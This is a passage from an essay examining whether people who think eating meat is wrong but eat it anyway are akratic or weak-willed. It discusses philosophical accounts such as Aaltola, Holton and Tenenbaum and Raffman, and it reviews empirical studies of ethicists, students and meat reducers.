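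Aaltola blames society as well as the individual. In *Politico-Moral Apathy and Omnivore's Akrasia* (2015), she argued that society produces many of the wants that defeat people's judgement. Marketing arouses emotions that make people want things, and a consumer society depends on people satisfying those wants at once, so self-control comes to look cold and unattractive. In such a society, eating meat seems natural and necessary, while vegans seem self-righteous. She wants campaigners to ask how cravings for meat are connected with social identity, education, the health system and financial institutions. In the 2019 paper she adds, following Amélie Rorty, that society gives people contradictory messages by teaching them both to love animals and to eat them.

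This is plausible, but it is hard to say how much it explains. The 2015 paper also claims, without giving a figure, that most people who are persuaded by the arguments go on eating animal products. And if marketing makes meat seem justified, it may be producing people like Colin rather than Ruth.

An obvious way to counter social pressure is with nudges, which change how options are presented without removing any, for example by making the vegetarian dish the default. Aaltola accepts that nudges work, and thinks they suit akratic people particularly well because such people already hold the relevant value. But she objects to relying on them, because the meat industry can manipulate people too and has far more power to do it, and because nudging treats people as creatures to be steered when they could learn to align their choices with their values themselves. Her "cultivation argument" is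 that we should focus on improving people's moral ability, including their empathy, temperance and self-control, while also using nudges.

The point about industry is a weak reason to prefer cultivation, because advertisers can undermine a person's temperance as easily as they can undermine a menu's nudge. The point about agency is stronger, but it doesn't apply to every nudge. If Maria asks the canteen to put the lentils first, she is using her moral ability to arrange her own nudge. Cultivation is also a remedy only if it changes what people eat.

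### What ethics professors eat

Ethics professors have had more practice than most people at reasoning about right and wrong, though Aaltola would say that moral ability involves more than reasoning. In early 2009, the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust sent a survey to 980 academics in five US states, and 58% replied. Their paper, *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2014), compared the opinions and behaviour of 198 ethics professors with those of 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments.

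Respondents rated "regularly eating the meat of mammals such as beef or pork" on a nine-point scale from very morally bad to very morally good. Later in the survey they reported how often they ate such meat and whether they had eaten it at their last evening meal. The detailed figures below come from a draft of the paper, *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (Schwitzgebel and Rust, 2011).

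| | Ethicists | Other philosophers | Other professors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated regularly eating mammal meat as morally bad | 60% | 45% | 19% |
| Ate it at their last evening meal | 37% | 33% | 45% |
| Average meals or snacks with it per week | 4.1 | 4.6 | 5.3 |
| Never ate it | 27% | 20% | 13% |
| Ate it at that meal, among those who rated it bad | 27% | 28% | 23% |
| Ate it at that meal, among those who didn't | 52% | 37% | 51% |

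The usual summary, that ethicists condemn meat far more often than other professors but eat about as much of it, relies on the question about the last evening meal, where the eight-point gap between ethicists and non-philosophers could easily be chance. The other measures are less discouraging. Ethicists were twice as likely as non-philosophers never to eat mammal meat, and this difference is probably real. People who claimed to eat a little meat seem to have understated it, since 21% of those who reported one meal a week had eaten it the evening before, and at most 14% would have if their reports were accurate. But only two of the 110 people who reported eating none had eaten it the evening before.

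The ethicists don't seem to have been unusually inconsistent either. That evening, 37% of them ate meat, compared with about 34% if they had eaten it at the same rates as non-philosophers who shared their opinion. *The Behavior of Ethicists*, Schwitzgebel and Rust's review of their research, likewise concludes that ethicists are neither more nor less likely than other professors to act on their stated moral attitudes.

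The people who might be akratic are those who rated meat eating as bad. Of the ethicists who did, 27% had eaten mammal meat the evening before, which is about 16% of all the ethicists. Some of them may be like Ruth, but probably not all. The question was about eating meat *regularly*, and someone who eats beef once a month can consistently think that eating it regularly is bad. Others may have had no alternative, or may have persuaded themselves at the table that it was acceptable. And someone can think that eating meat is morally bad without thinking it the worse choice all things considered.

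The survey also gives some support to the idea that people who really believed eating meat was very bad would stop. The harsher people's ratings were, the less likely they were to have eaten meat, and none of the twelve who chose "very morally bad" had eaten it at their last evening meal. But twelve people aren't many, and the cause may run in the other direction, since it is easier to condemn meat after giving it up.

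### What students buy after a class on meat

An experiment can test cause better than a survey can. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020), in *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, studied 1,332 students in four large philosophy courses at the University of California, Riverside. Cokelet and Singer, who is well known for his arguments against eating meat, expected students to buy less meat after a class on the ethics of eating it, but Schwitzgebel, with the ethics professors in mind, expected no detectable difference.

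About half of the discussion groups spent a week on the ethics of eating meat. Students in these groups read a ten-page article by James Rachels arguing that eating meat is wrong, could watch an eleven-minute video with footage from factory farms, and had one 50-minute discussion. The other groups did the same kind of work on giving to charity. About a week later, the researchers sent all the students an anonymous questionnaire. They also obtained 13,642 receipts for food that 495 of the students had bought on campus before and after the class, so they didn't need to rely on what students said they ate.

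In the meat groups, 43% agreed that eating the meat of factory-farmed animals is unethical, compared with 29% in the charity groups. Contrary to Schwitzgebel's prediction, the share of the meat groups' purchases of at least $4.99 that contained meat fell from 52% before the class to 45% afterwards, while the charity groups' share stayed at 52%.

If an extra 14% of students came to think meat unethical, and they had been buying it as often as everyone else, the share would fall by about seven points if they all stopped completely. It could also fall by seven points if many students cut down slightly and none stopped. So a 14-point difference in opinion and a seven-point fall in the share don't show that half of the newly persuaded students failed to act on their new view. Because the questionnaire was anonymous, we can't tell whether the students who changed their minds were the ones who bought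 less meat.

It is also unclear what caused the change. The teaching assistants chose which topic to teach, and vegetarians led all of the groups on meat. Some of them told their students what they ate. A student might have been convinced by Rachels' argument, upset by the video, or keen to be more like a teacher she admired. The researchers couldn't assign students to groups entirely at random, and they hadn't planned to use the receipts, so they didn't register that analysis in advance. In a follow-up with other classes, the same three researchers again found that students bought less meat after the instruction.

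This modestly supports Aaltola's view that moral education can change what people eat. It is also evidence against the idea that people's moral judgements about meat don't affect what they eat, though it can't show that those judgements caused the change.

### Aiming to be about average

Someone who thinks that eating meat is bad but does it anyway may not be failing at anything she was trying to do. Schwitzgebel (2018), in *Aiming for Moral Mediocrity*, suggests that most people notice how their peers behave and aim to be about as morally good as them, rather than to meet a fixed standard.

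His example is Max, an ethics professor who tells his students that the arguments for vegetarianism have convinced him that eating meat is morally bad. He answers their objections, then goes to the cafeteria and eats a cheeseburger. If Max aims to be about as good as his colleagues, friends and family, and most of them eat meat, he has met his aim, even though he looks like a textbook case of akrasia. His conclusion about meat has only lowered his opinion of everyone's behaviour, including his own.

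Part of Schwitzgebel's evidence is that people copy each other. Robert Cialdini and colleagues put up signs in an Arizona park where visitors were stealing petrified wood. When a sign asked visitors not to take any, 1.7% did, compared with 8.0% when a sign said that many past visitors had taken some. Other researchers have found that people who have just done something good sometimes allow themselves to behave worse afterwards. Schwitzgebel offers his claim as a conjecture. Even with the sign about past visitors, 92% of people took nothing, and there are doubts about whether some of the other results replicate.

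Even if Schwitzgebel is right about what Max aims at, Max may still be akratic, depending on what he judges best all things considered. He may think that the burger is morally bad but still the best lunch on balance, because he sees no strong reason to be morally better than his friends. In that case he isn't akratic, because he is doing what he judges best. But if he judges that he ought to aim higher, as Schwitzgebel thinks most of us should, and still aims to be average, he is akratic in his aim as well as in his choice of lunch.

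The conjecture also risks becoming true by definition. Schwitzgebel says we should judge where people are aiming by how they adjust, not by what they say. On this test, a student who claims to be aiming for a B+, gets a C+ and doesn't work any harder was only hoping for a B+. That is sensible if the student had every chance to work harder. But if a person's aim is wherever she ends up, nobody ever misses, and Ruth's case disappears as it did for Hare.

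So we would need to see how Max responds when the menu stays the same and only his beliefs about his peers change. If he learned that his colleagues eat much less meat than he had thought, and cut down without changing his mind about how bad eating meat is, he was probably aiming for average. It would be further evidence if he ate more meat after learning that he gives more to charity than they do. It would be less telling if he moved to a department where nearly everyone is vegetarian and stopped eating meat at work. That fits Schwitzgebel's view, but it also fits akrasia, because there would be fewer burgers to tempt him, and the wish to fit in may have been part of the temptation.

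We could also ask Max at the table which lunch would be best, all things considered, rather than whether meat is morally bad. And we could offer to let him order in the morning, before he can smell the grill. If he is content with being average, he has no reason to order anything except the cheeseburger. Ruth, given the same offer, might well order the lentils.

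## Broken resolutions and the vagueness of eating less

Colin wasn't akratic when he ordered his burger, but if he had resolved not to have one, he may still have been weak-willed. Richard Holton thinks philosophers who equate weakness of will with akrasia are confusing two different failings.

Holton defines weakness of will as giving up a resolution too readily. According to *How Is Strength of Will Possible?* (2003), a person does this when she unreasonably abandons a resolution because of the very desires she made it to withstand. Someone who plans to eat at one restaurant and then switches because she fancies another is only fickle, because she didn't make the plan to withstand that desire.

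Holton gives the example of a man who is convinced that he should give up meat but goes on eating it, which makes him akratic. If he has repeatedly vowed to stop and keeps giving in to steak, he is also weak-willed. But if he cheerfully admits that he never intended to stop, Holton thinks we would find him odd, and even blame him, without calling him weak-willed.

People can also be weak-willed without being akratic. Suppose Colin resolves on Friday to eat no meat at Saturday's barbecue. After smelling the sausages for two hours, he decides that he deserves one because he has had such a good week. He eats it believing that this is the best thing to do. *Strong-willed Akrasia* (Yao, 2017) describes the same shift in someone who turns down a second helping of ice cream and then decides that she has earned it. Ruth, at the same barbecue as Colin, never resolved anything. She thinks she shouldn't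 have a sausage but has one anyway, so she is akratic but not weak-willed in Holton's sense.

Yao argues that people can even be akratic and strong-willed at once. Suppose Nadia has resolved to eat no meat for a month, and her grandmother roasts a chicken for her. Nadia judges that it would be better, on balance, to eat it than to hurt her grandmother, but she refuses. She is acting against her better judgement, and sticking to her resolution takes determination.

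Holton thinks that people keep resolutions mainly by refusing to reconsider them. If Maria starts asking herself in the canteen queue whether her resolution was a good idea, she has already suspended it and will probably eat the burger. The craving may make her act against her judgement, distort her judgement, or make her act before she has judged anything. She is akratic only in the first case, but she may be weak-willed in all three.

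Even thinking about the benefits of holding out can make people give in, unless those benefits are much larger than the temptation. Holton also cites Walter Mischel's experiments, in which children could have one cookie now or two if they waited. They gave in sooner when they could see the cookies, including the two they were waiting for. When tempted, Maria might do better to distract herself with her phone than to think about her cholesterol.

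### What people mean by "weak-willed"

Holton originally claimed that this is what ordinary speakers mean by weakness of will. Alfred Mele objected that they also use the phrase for acting against one's judgement, and he surveyed students to test this. May and Holton (2010) describe his results in *What in the world is weakness of will?*. When Mele asked students for a definition, about 15% mentioned doing something one believes one shouldn't do, and only one student mentioned doing something one had decided or resolved not to do. When he offered them both definitions, 49% preferred the one about belief and 33% the one about decisions.

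Mele also told students about Joe, a smoker who judges that it would be best to quit on New Year's Eve but never decides to. Joe breaks no resolution, yet 80% agreed that he displayed "some weakness of will". May and Holton reply that Joe talks about having to psych himself up to decide, so some students may have thought he had resolved to make the decision and then failed. The answers also depended on the wording. When Mele gave other students the statement that Joe displayed *no* weakness of will, only 58% disagreed.

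May and Holton then ran experiments of their own. One of their characters, Newman, resembles Maria. His doctor has warned him about his weight, and he thinks it best to diet and plans to, but two weeks later he eats the doughnuts a colleague brings to work. The other stories in the first experiment involved two affairs and a football match. In the second experiment, all four stories were about Carl, who wants to go skydiving against his doctor's advice. People rated how strongly they agreed that the character displayed weakness of will, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

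| What the character goes against | First experiment (97 people) | Second experiment (274 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement and resolution | 5.57 | 4.01 |
| Judgement only | 4.29 | 3.00 |
| Resolution only | 4.19 | 3.54 |
| Neither | 3.08 | 2.00 |

Going against a judgement and breaking a resolution each raised the ratings, but neither was enough by itself to make people agree, on average, that someone had shown weakness of will. May and Holton conclude that the phrase has no neat definition in ordinary speech. Clear cases have several typical features, and people are less willing to use the phrase when fewer of those features are present.

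They suspected that the ratings for Carl were low because skydiving is morally neutral. In a third experiment, 117 students read about Phil, who has resolved to stay in and read but goes out with his friends. The students were more willing to call him weak-willed when the friends were going to pick fights with immigrants than when they were going to have pizza and watch a film. Even the version with pizza and French literature scored 5.23, well above Carl's 4.01, so moral neutrality can't be the whole explanation. People may also have been reluctant to call someone weak for jumping out of a plane.

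If the same is true of food, someone who thinks eating meat is wrong will be quicker to call Maria weak-willed than someone who doesn't, even if they agree about everything she thought and felt. That is a good reason not to rely on the label. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Holton became less sure about ordinary usage.

Philosophers still disagree about which failing is more basic. *Akrasia and Ordinary Weakness of Will* (2019) argues that akrasia is more basic, and that a broken resolution is a failed attempt to deal with it. This fits Maria if she resolves on Sunday because she expects to order burgers against her judgement on Monday. It fits Colin less well, because he needed protection from a change in his judgement.

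### When it is reasonable to drop the plan

Whether Maria was akratic depends only on what she judged and what she freely did. To decide whether she was weak-willed in Holton's sense, we also have to ask whether she should have kept her resolution. Dodd (2007) notes in *Weakness of will as intention-violation* that this is a normative question.

Holton imagines resolving to go without water for two days to see what it feels like. After a day the thirst is far worse than expected, and carrying on would be stubborn rather than strong-willed. He also thinks it reasonable to revise an intention when the reason for it no longer applies, or when keeping it would have bad consequences that one didn't foresee. So Maria could reasonably drop her resolution if a blood test showed that she was short of iron and her doctor told her to eat red meat, or if she changed jobs and the only place to buy lunch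 for miles around was a burger van. The smell of the grill doesn't justify dropping it, because she knew about the smell on Sunday and made the resolution in order to withstand it.

A resolution dropped because of new information can be harder to classify. Suppose Maria reads, while queuing, that saturated fat may be less harmful than doctors thought. According to Holton, a person who becomes convinced that her resolution rested on a false premise isn't weak-willed if she drops it, even if she was too easily convinced. But this doesn't hold if her new conviction is a rationalisation set off by her craving. It would help to know whether Maria would have believed the article without the craving, such as on Sunday evening after a large dinner.

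Alison McIntyre adds that we call people weak-willed only if we think their resolution was worth keeping. In her example, a newlywed resolves not to look at an attractive stranger on the bus and then looks again. People who think the resolution was silly won't call this weak. Yao doubts that weakness of will is always so bad, and admits to feeling little shame about eating too much bread before dinner. Yao compares strength of will to diligence, which people can show in bad projects as well as good ones. This seems right about meat, since Pavel, who sees nothing wrong with eating it, can still notice that a vegetarian friend's willpower failed at the barbecue.

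### Why former vegetarians stopped

Many people have given up a stricter plan than Maria's. In May 2014 the Humane Research Council (2014), now Faunalytics, surveyed 11,399 people in the US aged 17 and over. Of these, 1,387 had eaten a vegetarian or vegan diet at some point, and 1,166 of them (84%) had stopped. According to Faunalytics, about a third of those who stopped had kept to the diet for three months or less, and just over half for less than a year.

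The survey was taken at a single point in time, so the 84% doesn't measure the chance that a new vegetarian will give up. The survey counted people who had given up long before, and some of those who were still vegetarian in 2014 will have given up since.

In *Study of Current and Former Vegetarians and Vegans*, Asher, Green and colleagues (2015) sorted the reasons former vegetarians and vegans gave for stopping. Of 908 people with usable answers, only 51 mentioned cravings, the reason that sounds most like a broken resolution. 53 had only meant to try the diet or follow it for a while, often for religious or health reasons, so they may have done what they intended.

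The other answers are harder to interpret. There were 37 mentions of the diet being unnecessary or of a changed view of its benefits, but most of these people didn't explain what had changed. They may have thought it over calmly or been like Colin. Another 237 people gave health reasons, such as worries about protein or iron. These would be good reasons to stop if a doctor had found a deficiency, but the researchers couldn't tell whether one had. The largest group, 293 people, were dissatisfied with the food. It includes the people who mentioned cravings, but most of the group disliked the food, found it boring or wanted meat. Some may have discovered that they couldn't stand foods like tofu, while others may have given in to the temptation to eat meat.

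Respondents explained from memory why they had stopped. They weren't asked whether they had ever resolved to continue or what they thought as they ate their first piece of meat, so it is impossible to say how many of the 1,166 had been akratic, weak-willed or neither. Of the former vegetarians and vegans, 37% were interested in trying again, and 59% of those thought they were likely to. Some of them may have thought all along that they shouldn't eat meat, while others may have abandoned that view and later returned to it.

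On average, these people ate only slightly more than half as many servings of meat a day as the US population. Some may have failed to stay vegetarian but succeeded in eating less meat, though they may have eaten less than average to begin with.

### No single burger

A vegetarian knows she has failed if she eats any meat, but Maria only wants to eat less of it, so it is hard to say which burger would count as a failure.

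Warren Quinn described a problem of this kind in "The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer", and Tenenbaum and Raffman restate it in detail in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*. A woman wears a device that gives her a constant electric shock. We can suppose its dial runs from 0 to 1,000. Each time she turns it up by one she receives $100,000, but she can never turn it down again. Neighbouring settings feel the same to her, so at every step it seems foolish to refuse the money. But at 1,000 the pain is unbearable, and she would gladly return all the money to be back at 0.

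She prefers setting 1 to setting 0, setting 2 to setting 1, and so on up to 1,000, yet she prefers 0 to 1,000. These circular preferences violate the standard theory of rational choice, under which anyone who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. This is puzzling because each of her preferences seems sensible.

Maria's may too. Eating meat at 401 meals in a year rather than 400 makes no noticeable difference to her heart, and nobody would say that 400 was "less" but 401 wasn't. So at each lunch she would rather have the burger. But she would also rather eat meat at 300 meals a year than at 520, and if she follows her preference at every lunch she will end up at 520 again.

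Tenenbaum and Raffman call aims like this vague projects. Their main example is writing a book. A book takes many sessions of work, but skipping any one session wouldn't prevent the writer from finishing. She would often rather read the newspaper, but if she read it whenever she preferred to, she would never finish the book.

Tenenbaum and Raffman think that such a project requires a person to do enough over the whole period, but at any particular moment it only permits her to work on it. The author may go back to work even though she would rather read another article, but she doesn't have to. In the same way, Maria must choose the lentils often enough over the year, but she doesn't have to choose them at any particular lunch. If she reaches 520, she has been irrational over the year without being irrational at any meal, which they call "top-down irrationality".

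If they are right, Maria can completely fail to eat less meat without any of her meals being akratic. She may judge it best to eat less meat this year without ever judging it best to have the lentils today. In *Self-control and Akrasia*, Tappolet mentions this as one way to explain away an apparent case of akrasia. A woman who takes a third chocolate mousse may judge only that she should cut her calories overall, which she could do even if she ate this mousse.

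A blog post, *Do we have Vague Projects?* (2016), objects that such aims are really a matter of degree. On this view, every burger makes things slightly worse, and Maria isn't aiming for a vague level that counts as "less". If 520 burgers do her more harm than they are worth, then so does the average burger, and at least some of them were a mistake.

In *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, Elson objects on different grounds, arguing that Tenenbaum and Raffman fail to show that most vague projects, or even the self-torturer's choices, are more than cases of the sorites paradox. In that paradox, adding one grain of sand never seems to turn something into a heap, yet adding enough grains does. If vague projects are only another case of it, they give us no reason to change the theory of rational choice.

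The point about grading seems right if Maria is worried about cholesterol, since the harm presumably adds up. But it doesn't make her akratic. If she thought each burger was worth it, she made many small mistakes, but each time she did what she judged best.

### Letting one meal stand for the rest

An obvious remedy is to set a numerical limit. This follows what White (2017) describes as the most common solution to Quinn's puzzle, which is that the self-torturer should adopt a reasonable plan about when to stop and then stick to it. White considers this solution incomplete. If Maria resolves to eat meat at no more than five meals a week, a sixth breaks her resolution, even if it makes no noticeable difference to her heart.

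Tenenbaum and Raffman doubt that going past such a limit has to be irrational. If the self-torturer plans to stop at 25 but stops at 26, she has another $100,000 and can't feel the difference. Similarly, if Maria eats six meat meals a week, she eats 312 a year, still 40% below 520. Michael Bratman defends sticking to the plan because someone who abandons it can expect to keep going to the end and regret it. Tenenbaum and Raffman ask why a rational person should expect that, when she could stop a little later. Maria has more reason to worry, since she has already gone a year without cutting down. If her limit rises by one each week, she will be back at ten in five weeks.

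The psychiatrist George Ainslie explained how a single meal can come to matter much more than this. Holton illustrates Ainslie's idea with a smoker who wants to give up for good, but whose preference changes whenever a cigarette is close. As long as she thinks she can smoke this one and still give up soon, she will smoke it every time. But if she comes to believe that resisting this cigarette means she will give up for good, and that smoking it means she won't, her choice about it becomes a choice about the whole series of cigarettes.

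With a personal rule, Maria can look at her sixth meat meal in the same way. Her choice between a burger and lentils becomes a choice between a burger today along with 520 meat meals a year, and lentils today along with 260. She prefers the second option, so her wish to eat less meat can outweigh her wish for this burger.

This works only if she believes that so much depends on one meal, and Holton doubts that a reasonable person would. Resolutions can get harder to keep over the first few weeks, so resisting once doesn't show that she will go on resisting. And many smokers quit only after several attempts, so one failure doesn't show that she will never succeed. Holton also thinks that keeping a resolution feels like a struggle rather than like satisfying the stronger of two desires. But he accepts that people who believe so much depends on one choice are more likely to persist.

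A fixed meatless day is easy to apply, because Maria always knows whether it is Monday. But it covers only two of her lunches and dinners a week. It would cut at most 104 meat meals a year, a fifth of her total, and only if she used to eat meat at both Monday meals and doesn't make up for it on Tuesday. A limit of five a week would cut 260, but she would have to count honestly. It would also do little to restrain her until she had eaten all five, and she might then have to go a whole weekend without meat.

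Rules also make people rigid. If Maria treats each Monday's choice as a choice for the whole year, she has to refuse the lamb at a friend's Monday wedding, although eating it would do her no noticeable harm. She could make an exception for weddings, which are rare and easy to recognise. An exception for "special occasions" would be riskier, because she might soon count a bad day at work as one.

The belief that makes a rule effective can also lead people to give up after one lapse. If Maria thinks that eating meat this Monday means she won't cut down this year, then once she has eaten it, she has no reason to hold back on Tuesday. Some of the former vegetarians and vegans studied by Asher and colleagues said it was too difficult to be "pure" or that meat was fine in moderation. A weekly limit makes giving up less likely because Maria gets a fresh start every week. But the easier it is to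 start again, the less reason she has to think that any one meal determines whether she'll cut down.

### Which survey answers could express a resolution

Only one of the survey answers about eating less meat, "I am currently trying", implies an intention, so only that answer could express a resolution. But people can try to eat less meat without expecting temptation, for example because they never liked it much.

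Someone who says she is trying to eat less meat may have made a resolution, but her statement doesn't include an amount, so nobody could identify the meal at which she broke it. A pollster could instead ask whether she agrees that "I have decided to eat meat at no more than five meals a week, even when I feel like having more." If she then ate meat at a sixth meal that week, someone would also have to ask her soon afterwards whether she still held to that decision when she ate it, to find out whether the meal was a lapse.

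## What meat reducers eat, want and regret

In *Paths that lead astray*, Laffan, Lades and Delaney (2023) asked 633 people in the UK who intended to eat less meat to recall the previous day's meals. Participants were asked whether they had wanted meat at each meal, whether they had eaten it and, if so, whether they regretted it.

The researchers found these people on Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys. In late October 2021 they asked a sample of 1,492 people that matched the UK population in age, sex and ethnicity, "Do you intend to reduce your consumption of meat in the coming four weeks?" They counted anyone who answered "probably yes" or "definitely yes" as a meat reducer. The question doesn't specify an amount, but unlike most pollsters' questions, it is about an intention and has a time limit.

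About one in five meat eaters had this intention. The paper gives both 20.3% and 21.5%, apparently because the two figures leave out different people. The first is a share of the 1,395 people left after removing only vegans and vegetarians, so it seems to include about 42 pescatarians, who eat fish but not meat. The second matches a table of 1,296 people by sex, age and ethnicity, of whom 279 had the intention. Pescatarians would account for fewer than half of the 99 people missing from the table, and it isn't clear who the others are.

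Both figures are well below the one in Çoker and van der Linden (2020), who also asked people in the UK about the next four weeks. Just under 34% of their sample said they were at least somewhat likely to eat less meat. The difference may again be because more people predict a change than intend one.

Laffan and colleagues also sent their question to 3,000 more people to find enough reducers, so the 633 aren't a representative sample. One week and three weeks after a further survey in early November, they invited the reducers to describe the previous day's breakfast, lunch and dinner in their own words, then answer questions about each meal. Describing the meals first is supposed to help people remember them. They collected data on 2,777 meals, or between four and five per person on average.

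### Most of the meat meals caused no regret

The reducers wanted meat at 33.1% of these meals (an appendix gives 35.3%), ate it at 26.9%, and ate and regretted it at 12.5%. So they ate meat at about 748 meals and regretted it at about 347 of them, or 46%.

They wanted meat more often than they ate it, so they must also have gone without it at 170 or more meals where they wanted it. But "wanting" included just thinking that some meat would be nice, so going without it at many of these meals may not have taken much self-control.

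Laffan and colleagues asked about regret because an intention to eat less meat doesn't cover every meal. Someone may intend to cut down this month without intending to skip meat at Sunday dinner with her family. They thought the meals people regretted were the most likely to show a real gap between intention and behaviour.

Many reducers could also have eaten chicken for dinner without going against their intentions, even though the study counted it as meat. In the representative sample, 90% of reducers intended to eat less red meat, but only 41% intended to eat less poultry.

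The 46% counts very mild regret the same as strong regret. People answered on a five-point scale from "not at all" to "very much", and the researchers counted every answer above "not at all".

### Whether regret shows a lapse

These people reported their regret the day after the meal, but a meal is a lapse only if the person still held her judgement or resolution when she ate it. Their regret therefore doesn't show whether the meal was akratic. Colin believed at Saturday's barbecue that he deserved a sausage, so he wasn't akratic, even if he regrets it on Sunday morning. Ruth may have thought all along that she shouldn't have one, which would make her akratic, and still feel no regret because she enjoyed it so much.

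Two of the same researchers, Lades and Delaney (2024), discuss this problem in *Self-control failures, as judged by themselves*. They describe a common way to identify self-control failures, which is to look for someone who makes a plan, acts against it and then regrets it. They object that people can depart from a plan for many reasons, including new information, and that an outsider often can't tell which. They also ask why what someone wanted before and after a meal should count for more than what she wanted during it. She might reasonably decide while eating that enjoying the meal matters more than keeping to her plan.

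The second objection has some force in Colin's case, because his views on Saturday and Sunday differ and we would have to choose between them. It has less force in Ruth's case, because she already thought at the table that she shouldn't eat the sausage.

Lades and Delaney prefer a stricter test, which counts a failure only when someone tries to resist a desire and then acts on it anyway. They asked 248 people at a university, most of them young, to reconstruct the previous day. The participants reported 758 desires to eat, tried to resist 227 of them and gave in to 57 of those. They satisfied 469 desires in total, so only about 12% of the eating they reported was a failure on this test. This figure can't be compared directly with the 46%, because the desires were for any food and the participants hadn't all said they intended to eat less of it. But it suggests that people often eat what they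 want without trying to stop themselves.

This test misses some failures, as Lades and Delaney acknowledge, because people can act on a desire before they have thought of resisting it. It would also miss a failure by Ruth if she judged that she shouldn't have a sausage but made no effort to refuse it. Laffan and colleagues had planned to count failures similarly, as occasions when people wanted meat, tried to resist it and ate it. They left that analysis for later work, so their paper doesn't show how many meat meals followed a failed attempt to resist.

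The question itself may also have made people feel guilty. The reducers had told the researchers that they intended to eat less meat, and the same researchers were now asking whether they regretted eating it. Laffan and colleagues accept that some people may have felt guilty only because the survey made them think about the meal, or may have wanted to seem guilty.

The question doesn't seem to have produced all of the regret. If it had, we would expect people to regret about the same share of their meat meals whatever their reasons for eating them. Instead, when taste mattered more to their choice, they were more likely to eat meat but no more likely to eat it and regret it. The researchers suggest that people may be more comfortable choosing meat when the alternatives seem less tasty. If so, some of these people were probably doing what they judged best.

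Regret was also more common when the situation involved negative feelings, but this result may be partly circular because the questionnaire gave guilt as an example of a negative feeling.

The 46% is therefore not a count of lapses. Regret is some evidence that a meal was a lapse, but we would need to know what the person thought when she ate it. The lack of regret about the other meals is probably better evidence that most of them weren't lapses, because people who had just told researchers they wanted to cut down had little reason to hide regret.

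### Caring about animals and eating as much meat

The researchers also asked people why they intended to eat less meat, allowing several reasons. In the representative sample, 73% of reducers named health, 63% the environment and 52% animal welfare. Among the 633 who reported their meals, those who named animal welfare wanted meat less often than those who didn't, and were more likely to eat it and regret it. Those who named health wanted meat more often than those who didn't. Naming the environment wasn't clearly associated with wanting meat or regretting eating it, and none of the three reasons was associated with how often people ate meat.

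This resembles omnivore's akrasia, since concern for animals was associated with more regret but not with eating less meat. But people can name animal welfare as a reason to cut down without thinking that eating meat is wrong. The data also don't rule out that people who named animal welfare ate meat somewhat less often than the others, or slightly more often. If they used to eat more meat than the others, they might also have cut down more.

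These people wanted meat less often but didn't clearly eat it less often, which is odd. A larger share of the meat they ate may have been eaten out of habit, or because somebody else had cooked it. If so, they don't fit the usual picture of akrasia, in which someone gives in to a craving against their own judgement.

### Where they ate it

The reducers were more likely to want, eat and regret meat at dinner than at breakfast, and with partners, friends or relatives than alone. The same was true at meals that weren't routine and in cafés and restaurants. What their companions ate seems to have mattered more than having company. When the people around them were eating meat, the odds that they ate it too were 14 times as high. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so this would raise a 10% chance to about 61%. Someone else had chosen the food at 8.4%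 of meals, and people were more likely both to eat meat at these meals and to regret it. If Maria's mother serves her beef and there is nothing else to eat, eating it isn't weakness of will, even if she regrets it afterwards. Some of these situations may simply be occasions when people in general eat more meat, since Laffan and colleagues cite earlier research in which the British population as a whole also ate more of it on Sundays, with family and when eating out.

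### Less than what?

These findings don't show whether the reducers failed to eat less meat, because the paper doesn't compare what they ate with what they had eaten before. Someone who used to eat meat at ten meals a week, and now eats it at six and regrets three of those, has still eaten less meat, as she intended.

Someone who eats three meals a day and has meat at 26.9% of them eats it between five and six times a week. If Maria never has meat for breakfast, her ten meat meals are 48% of her total. In *Meating Conflict*, a 2022 study of people who feel torn about meat, participants kept a food diary and reported meat at 46.3% of their meals on average. The British reducers may have eaten meat less often because they were succeeding, because they had never eaten much of it, or because of how the researchers chose their participants.

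Recording people's meals before and after they start cutting down can separate some of these possibilities. In *Self‐control strategies to reduce meat consumption*, Seffen, König and Dohle (2026) recruited 156 German students who ate meat at least four times a week and were willing to eat less. For the first week the students ate as usual and kept a diary, and 41% of their main meals contained meat. The researchers then told them to cut down for three weeks, and the figure fell to 28%. When they did eat meat, their average portion shrank from about 112 grams to 99.

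The British reducers' 27% is very close to the figure the German students reached after cutting down. The groups differ too much for this to prove that the British reducers had also cut down, but it is a good reason not to treat 27% as evidence of failure.

Seffen and colleagues tested daily tips on self-control, but the students who received only reminders to fill in their diaries also cut down on meat. A month after the tips stopped, those students were still eating about 20 grams less meat per main meal than in the first week. This is encouraging, but they had volunteered for a study about eating less meat, and the researchers had told them to eat less of it and paid them to report what they ate every day. We don't know what they would have done if they had formed the same intention by themselves.

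In the British study's one comparison over time, people reported eating meat less often in the second diary than in the first, and were less likely to report eating it and regretting it. They may have been making progress, but they also knew by then what the questions would be, and Laffan and colleagues suggest that some may have chosen to take part again after a day when they had eaten less meat.

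### What a percentage of variation means

Researchers also describe the gap between intentions and behaviour by how much of the variation in people's behaviour is due to their intentions. In an older analysis of environmentally friendly behaviour that Laffan and colleagues cite, intentions explained 27% of the variation.

The 27% is the share of the variation in people's behaviour that their intentions explain, not the share of people who did as they intended. Suppose it were also 27% for eating meat, and we had to guess how much meat each person ate over four weeks. If we knew nothing about them, our best guess for each person would be the average for everyone. If we knew what each person intended, we could guess better, and the sum of our squared errors would be 27% smaller. But our typical error would shrink by only about 15%, so many of our guesses would still be poor.

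The share of variation that intention explains isn't a success rate. Suppose 100 people all intend to halve the amount of meat they eat, and all of them do. They had the same intention, so it explains none of the differences in how much they now eat, although nobody failed. Now suppose only 50 of the 100 intend to cut down, and nobody changes what they eat. If those 50 already ate meat at five meals a week and the others at ten, intention explains 100% of the variation, although all 50 failed.

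The unexplained part of the variation doesn't have to come from weakness of will either. People fall ill, go on holiday or run out of money, and they misremember what they ate. Memory errors would lower the percentage of variation explained even if everyone had eaten exactly as they intended.

Laffan and colleagues seem to make this mistake when they take the 27% to mean that good intentions often don't lead to action. That may well be true, but the 27% doesn't show it. Seffen and colleagues cite a more relevant figure, that people carry out only about half of their intentions. But this covers intentions of every kind, and it is much easier to tell whether someone has kept an intention to see a dentist than an intention to eat less meat.

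### How to measure the gap

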